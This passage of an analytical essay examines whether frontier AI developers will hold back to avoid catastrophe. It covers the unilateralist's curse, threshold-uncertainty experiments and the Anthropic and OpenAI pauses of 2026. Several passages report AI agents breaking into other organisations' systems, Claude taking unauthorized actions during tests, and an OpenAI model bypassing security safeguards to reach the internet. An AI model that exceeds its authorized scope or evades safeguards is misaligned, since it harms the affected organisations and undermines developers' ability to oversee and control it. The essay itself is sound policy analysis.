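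When leaders have been more specific, they have disagreed. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", without defining the phrase. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Altman described the severity of the worst case but not its probability when he said in January 2023 that it was "lights out for all of us". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged a danger in July 2025 without saying how large or how near it was. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that his company would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

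Amodei was more precise about timing in an essay on September 12, 2026, warning that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, possibly within six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how other AI leaders responded over the next nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was correct. They could say this without accepting Amodei's six months or his 25% figure, and Berkowitz questioned whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

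People who accept that AI is dangerous can still disagree about whether slowing down would help. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees, writing that democracies can safely slow down only as far as their companies' lead over China's allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. But according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he also thinks that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer.

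Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that developing it in the open was safer. Axios reported in September 2026 that President Trump thought the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president. ABC News lists Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

All these people have interests that make their statements hard to interpret. Huang sells chips, and a slowdown might reduce his sales. Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their appeal was an attempt to shape regulation in their favor or an election-season trick. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A developer deciding whether to trust a rival's pause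 therefore has to guess what the rival really believes.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several developers are considering the same step, which would be disastrous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* developers goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^*N*, which is 10% with one developer, 27% with three and 61% with nine.

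Even if every actor is careful, unbiased and concerned only with the common good, the most optimistic one still decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. The formula is the same as for developers whose systems might fail independently, but here the danger comes from errors of judgment.

In the paper's main example, a step has a true value of −1, and each actor's estimate of that value contains a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would mistake the step for a good one about 16% of the time. With four actors, at least one makes that mistake about half the time, and with five, 58% of the time.

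Bostrom and his coauthors give the real case of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realized in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb possible and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and his coauthors credit this disclosure with starting the British bomb project, though historians usually give more of the credit to a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, but by then he could not stop it.

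The 61% figure depends heavily on the developers judging independently. AI developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and run similar tests, so they may well make the same mistakes. If all nine always reached the same verdict, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to 10%, but all nine would go ahead whenever that verdict was wrong. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance that at least one goes ahead would be about 36%.

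Sharing evidence helps more when it lets people correct one another. If the five actors in the example averaged their estimates before deciding, the chance of going ahead wrongly would drop from 58% to about 1%. A majority vote would lower it to about 3%. Both figures assume that every actor accepts the group's decision, but a developer that stands to profit from going first may not. A vote among frontier developers would also leave out many of the people most worried about AI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out.

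Actors who can't confer could each demand a wider margin of safety. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. In their example, that cuts the chance of a wrong decision from about 50% to 9%. If only one of the four follows this rule, the chance is still 42%.

The curse also works in reverse when one actor can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. If a pause among nine developers fails as soon as one leaves, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking the pause is pointless, it will fail 61% of the time. But scientists have kept to a pause while disagreeing about the risk. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the moratorium held until a conference in Asilomar, California, drew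 up safety rules in February 1975.

The crystal ball effect, which is leaders' ability to foresee the devastation of nuclear war, matters more as the number of nuclear states grows. Hardly any leader would think an attack on a nuclear-armed rival harmless. If each leader had a one in a thousand chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of nine would make it would be under 1%. AI developers can't foresee the consequences of their actions as clearly, so each new developer adds more to the risk that someone misjudges them than each new nuclear state does.

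### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Even if developers agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe, they might not know which system would cause one first. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this kind of uncertainty with climate change in mind, though they did not mention the climate to their participants.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. The students first made non-binding announcements of how many chips they meant to buy, then made their real choices.

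With a known threshold of 150 chips, each member's fair share is 15, which cost €6 and save the buyer €15 if the others also buy their shares. In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Once the group has 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. Including the usual €0.05, a chip that costs €1 returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group as a whole, so each member would prefer that the others buy it.

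| Threshold | Loss per member | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not hurt cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. In 16 of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, the students bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. Students facing an uncertain threshold had promised slightly more than those who knew it, but at least three-quarters of them bought less than they had promised. Among those who knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as much as they had promised. That is a reason to be cautious about AI leaders' promises to slow down while nobody knows where the danger begins.

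Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tried narrower ranges, again with ten groups of ten for each. Four groups made sure of avoiding catastrophe when the threshold was between 145 and 155. None avoided it when the range was 140 to 160 or 135 to 165. (The paper also gives results for a known threshold and for 100 to 200, but they match the 2012 figures so closely that they appear to come from the same groups.)

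Their theory predicts such a sudden change. If the range is *R* chips wide, one more chip is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds the €1 price only when *R* is below about 15.8.

AI developers are far less certain than that about where the danger begins. But the limit grows with the size of the loss. If each student had stood to lose €150, the limit would have been about 158 chips, and cooperation could have been stable even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. People who believe their lives are at stake might therefore cooperate despite uncertainty that prevented cooperation among students playing for €15, but they might not, because buying nothing remains an equilibrium.

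The students all saw the same range with the same odds, but AI developers have no agreed odds. Previous studies conflict on whether the lack of agreement makes things worse, according to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that fear of an uncertain threshold is not enough and that treaties need their own penalties. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stay out.

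### Whether a smaller disaster would create agreement

An early accident might show developers where the danger begins. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested a harmless version of such a warning in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40. Over ten rounds, the players chose how much to pay into a common fund, and if the fund fell short of a threshold, they lost 90% of their remaining money. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly received better information about the threshold.

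| What the group knew about the threshold | Groups that paid in at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 70% |

The vaguer warning made little difference. Groups given the precise warning paid in significantly more during the second half than groups given no warning. But with only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 70% and 30% was not statistically significant. Only 20% of the groups given the precise warning reached the $132 that would have ruled out catastrophe, though it would have cost just $22 a person.

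Those players all believed the warning, but people would argue about what an AI accident meant. Suppose one leader thinks there is a 25% chance that the next generation of systems is catastrophically dangerous, and another thinks there is a 1% chance. Then an accident occurs that is five times as likely if the systems are dangerous as if they are not. If both leaders reason correctly, the first one's estimate rises to about 63% and the second's to about 5%. The accident moves them further apart, and the second is still below the 10% threshold at which holding back made sense. An accident a thousand times as likely if the systems are dangerous would bring both above 90%, but evidence that strong might require a terrible accident.

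Tan doubts that an accident would slow the race, even if it changed everyone's mind, because he assumes a rival will go ahead regardless. But an accident that frightened both sides could undermine that assumption by giving each more reason to expect the other to stop.

Nye thinks nuclear war was less likely in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, because leaders had learned from the crisis or been terrified by it. But they already agreed about what a war would do, so they only had to learn how easily one could start.

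Reactor safety is the best counterexample to Tan. The meltdown at Three Mile Island led American power companies to inspect one another's plants, and the much worse accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 led to similar cooperation between East and West. Within five months, governments from both blocs had adopted a convention requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents. In 1989, reactor operators from both blocs founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which organizes inspections by members from other countries.

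After Chernobyl, countries still disagreed about whether to keep using nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, while France kept building reactors. An AI accident might likewise persuade developers to share test results but not to slow down. Reactor operators also had no prize to win by skipping inspections, so their example does little to answer Tan's worry about a winner-takes-all race.

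AI's failures so far have not settled the argument over its risk. The leaders' agreement of September 2026 came after a summer of break-ins by AI agents and days after the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI threatened humanity. Sacks saw the same events and was unconvinced. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the Associated Press that people don't tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant AI failures. An airline crash indisputably kills identifiable people, whereas the breach of Australia's Medicare portal exposed some statistics and file names.

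An accident can even make developers less worried than they were before if they find and repair the fault that caused it, whether or not the repair will work on a more capable system.

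## What AI developers did as the risk became visible in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed training or releasing AI models several times, citing safety. These delays are the most direct evidence on step 4 of the hopeful argument, that frontier developers will hold back from actions that risk an AI catastrophe.

The table lists the main ones. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns general abilities from a huge body of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

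| When | What the company held back | Trigger it gave | Length | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic: release of Claude Mythos | Danger to the public | About 4 months | Sales of other Claude models |
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Growing risk of testing models in-house | 2 weeks | Release of GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards |
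| August | Anthropic: some riskier training, new product features | Claude's unauthorized actions during tests | Several weeks | Other training |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model reached the internet without permission | Not stated | Existing products |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Not stated | Existing products |
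| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident, but "a higher standard of safety" | At least 6 weeks | Smaller-scale research, existing products |

### A pledge withdrawn and a model withheld

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each one required. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On February 24 it dropped that promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic mainly justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

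Tan's model rests on the same reasoning, since a developer that waits gains no safety if its rival goes ahead. Anthropic still said that AI might be catastrophically dangerous, but it no longer believed that its own pause would do much to reduce the danger. This counts against the simple version of step 4, in which fear of catastrophe is enough by itself.

Yet Anthropic also began its longest delay of the year in February. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile account of the company's year, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back until June. The delay kept the model from the general public but did not stop the company from developing it. It also failed to keep out an unauthorized group, which got access to Mythos in April on the day Anthropic announced it.

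In June Anthropic argued that frontier development needed a pause but that it couldn't pause alone, because less cautious developers would carry on. The LessWrong post *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* notes that many readers took this for lip service. Tech Trenches called it a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. That is a fair complaint about a promise that depends on everyone, but the condition doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere. In several of the race models, a developer that sincerely wanted to avoid a catastrophe would also wait only if it expected its rivals to wait.

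### The August pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, about a month after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It used the two-week pause to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, then restarted it on August 28, according to its post "Path to Astra". On September 3 it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Meta was speeding up in the meantime, judging by the PYMNTS headline.

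Anthropic described its own measures at the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and assigned its pretraining researchers to build safeguards. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. This condition is more reassuring than a fixed end date for the pause, although Anthropic wrote the criteria and decided when its teams had met them.

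Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

By then, people at the leading companies had also called for more coordination on the speed of development in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Axios describes the companies themselves as signing it, but Anthropic said only that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed.

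### The September essay and the accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He urged every frontier company to act as if its own agents had carried it out.

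He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. But he thought an additional year or two before models reached critical capability levels could now greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He compared this last step to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. The comparison is optimistic, because the speed of AI research is much harder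 to observe than a missile silo.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay within hours. Berkowitz notes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. But the slowdown the leaders had in mind was modest. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Altman, quoted in Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), said progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it otherwise might be.

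Governments were less receptive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Later that month, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the pause to an internal model that had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI was also shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

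The following day Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its commitments concern oversight more than the speed of AI development.

### The November announcements

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. He said no security incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

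According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to working on security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were to follow. Anthropic was also training sensitive models on isolated computers and had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems. Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for part of the delay.

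He considered six weeks a substantial concession because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. He put the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, and six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that. But Anthropic had been speeding up. METR, which had studied the company's internal data, estimated in November that it was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company working at twice its former speed would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year if it stopped completely for six weeks.

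The doubling is uncertain. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. At the low end, the same calculation gives 1.15 times as much progress, so the delay would offset about half the increase in speed.

Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining begins. Anthropic's stock market filing, made public on October 26, offers some corroboration of the delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company told prospective investors it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month, and that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. This appears to be the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. Even Tech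 Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they suggested a series of capability thresholds and said a developer should cross each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. To cross the first, it would have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

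They proposed measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI published its scores for models since GPT-3.5, although these help competitors see where it stands. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that scores may not be comparable between companies, which train on different data and divide text into pieces differently. The measure may also miss large improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI gave no figure for the first threshold, and its post announced no new pause.

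### Whether rivals slowed too

Several race models suggest that one developer's restraint is more useful if it leads others to hold back. In Gan's model, for example, two labs slow down somewhat when a third does. In 2026 there was only one clear case of a company matching another's restraint, when OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access to outside evaluators. That promise delays nothing by itself, and it has proved hard to keep. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the companies' steps but finds that evaluators don't get the full access an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

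Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in August, but each had its own reason to stop, because its agents had recently broken into other organizations' systems. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's essay and in the same week that OpenAI paused its most advanced training. Anthropic released two more models on November 9, while holding back pretraining. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November.

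A release shows little about how fast a company is training its next model, so rivals may have slowed down in ways outsiders couldn't see. The companies have this problem too, and Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. They said the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

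### Why the companies held back

Security failures are the simplest explanation for the pauses in August and September. Both companies had lost control of agents during training or testing, and they stopped the work most likely to cause another loss of control while they fixed the environments. They would have had reason to do this even if they thought the worst outcome was a lawsuit and bad publicity.

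The November delay had no such trigger, so it looks more like it was motivated by fear of catastrophe. But Anthropic gave a narrower reason in its filing, which was to protect the model's trained parameters from theft. Those parameters would be among the company's most valuable property, and a purely commercial business would also want to secure them before spending heavily on a new model. Amodei's other reason, improving the model's alignment, is harder to explain commercially.

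Liability may have contributed. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company told investors people could sue it over harm its models caused and that it might not have adequate insurance. After one break-in by its agents, a developer would find it harder to convince a court that it could not have foreseen another. The threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to prevent accidents that people survive, but no added reason to prevent one that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to sue.

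The companies also had reason to worry about regulators and the public. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had not caused it. This shared downside was commercial, much like the one that led nuclear power companies to inspect each other after Three Mile Island. It was also more immediate than extinction. When Amodei published his September essay, midterm elections were less than two months away and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

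Anthropic's stock market listing may explain the timing of its announcements better than it explains the delay itself. The company listed on November 19, raised about $81 billion, and published Amodei's essay 11 days later. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, which suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as much of a loss. But index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the announcement. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay as a business risk before the listing. By contrast, Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

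No single motive explains all six delays. The two companies were most willing to stop just after their own systems had failed, as Shah's case for careful developers would predict. That case also depends on failures being early and small enough to learn from, as they were in 2026.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules of their own industry to protect themselves from competition.

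The law Amodei proposed in November gives the charge some support. It would require developers at or near the frontier to pay for testing, evaluators and waiting periods, which a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford more easily than one still trying to catch up. Critics also point to a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Anthropic said it would revise that part, and Amodei's November essay argued that states should be free to go further than federal law.

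In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the journalist Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said. The economist Alex Tabarrok argued instead that real regulatory capture mostly happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas AI companies are arguing for rules in front of a public that distrusts them. The leaked bill weakens his argument a little, because Anthropic had been promoting the bill out of public view.

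A company can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer rules that suit it. Regulatory capture explains what Anthropic asked of Congress better than it explains the delays, because a law can burden competitors, while a company that postpones its own training gives them time to catch up. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both held back some of their most advanced work, which partly meets Sacks's September challenge to slow down without waiting for the government.

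### Antitrust law

American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among AI companies to develop more slowly could count as one even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

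Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News. Both can be right, because each company can slow down on its own, let in evaluators and publish what it is doing. A rival that sees this may decide to slow down as well. The legal danger arises when companies promise each other to keep to a certain pace.

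In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to resume racing doesn't require a contract either, because each firm only reacts to what the other does. But the threat works only if the firms can see each other's progress. They might have to share sensitive information to do that, which could raise its own antitrust questions.

Legislation would avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. Amodei also thinks only a law would ensure everyone complies. In September the White House opposed a slowdown, so the companies could not count on the support their joint plans required.

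### Restraint when the prize is close

All these delays happened within ten months, and none is known to have lasted longer than about four months. Almost everything known about them comes from the two companies. The delays suggest only that developers will give up weeks or a few months of progress on some of their work, especially after a failure of their own. They don't show whether a company would give up a decisive advantage, because none has yet had to make that choice.

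A developer may be most tempted not to stop when it is about to complete an AI system that can build its own successor without human help. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as Anthropic presenting such a system as its core business plan and warning that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. On that reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose by stopping at the point where stopping might matter most. Tan's model makes the same prediction about a developer whose rival is close behind.

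One of Anthropic's November measures does concern that stage. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes limits on recursive self-improvement among his principles for legislation and suggests an initial legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a significantly better model every seven weeks, a two-week wait would keep the newest one out of such research for less than a third of the time. With a 60-day wait, the next model would arrive before the wait ended, so the company would always be doing that research with an older model.

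Anthropic has adopted the shorter wait of 14 days, which it calls an experiment, and exempts research on safety, security and alignment. Tech Trenches points out that the company decides what counts as safety research, and that nobody has said who, if anyone, checks that it complies.

Amodei still considers it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop developing AI altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The company's earlier pledge to pause had named levels of capability and the safeguards each required, but the company withdrew that pledge as its models grew more powerful. The new promise has no such conditions, and, as thezvi objects, Amodei doesn't explain how the company would know when to stop.
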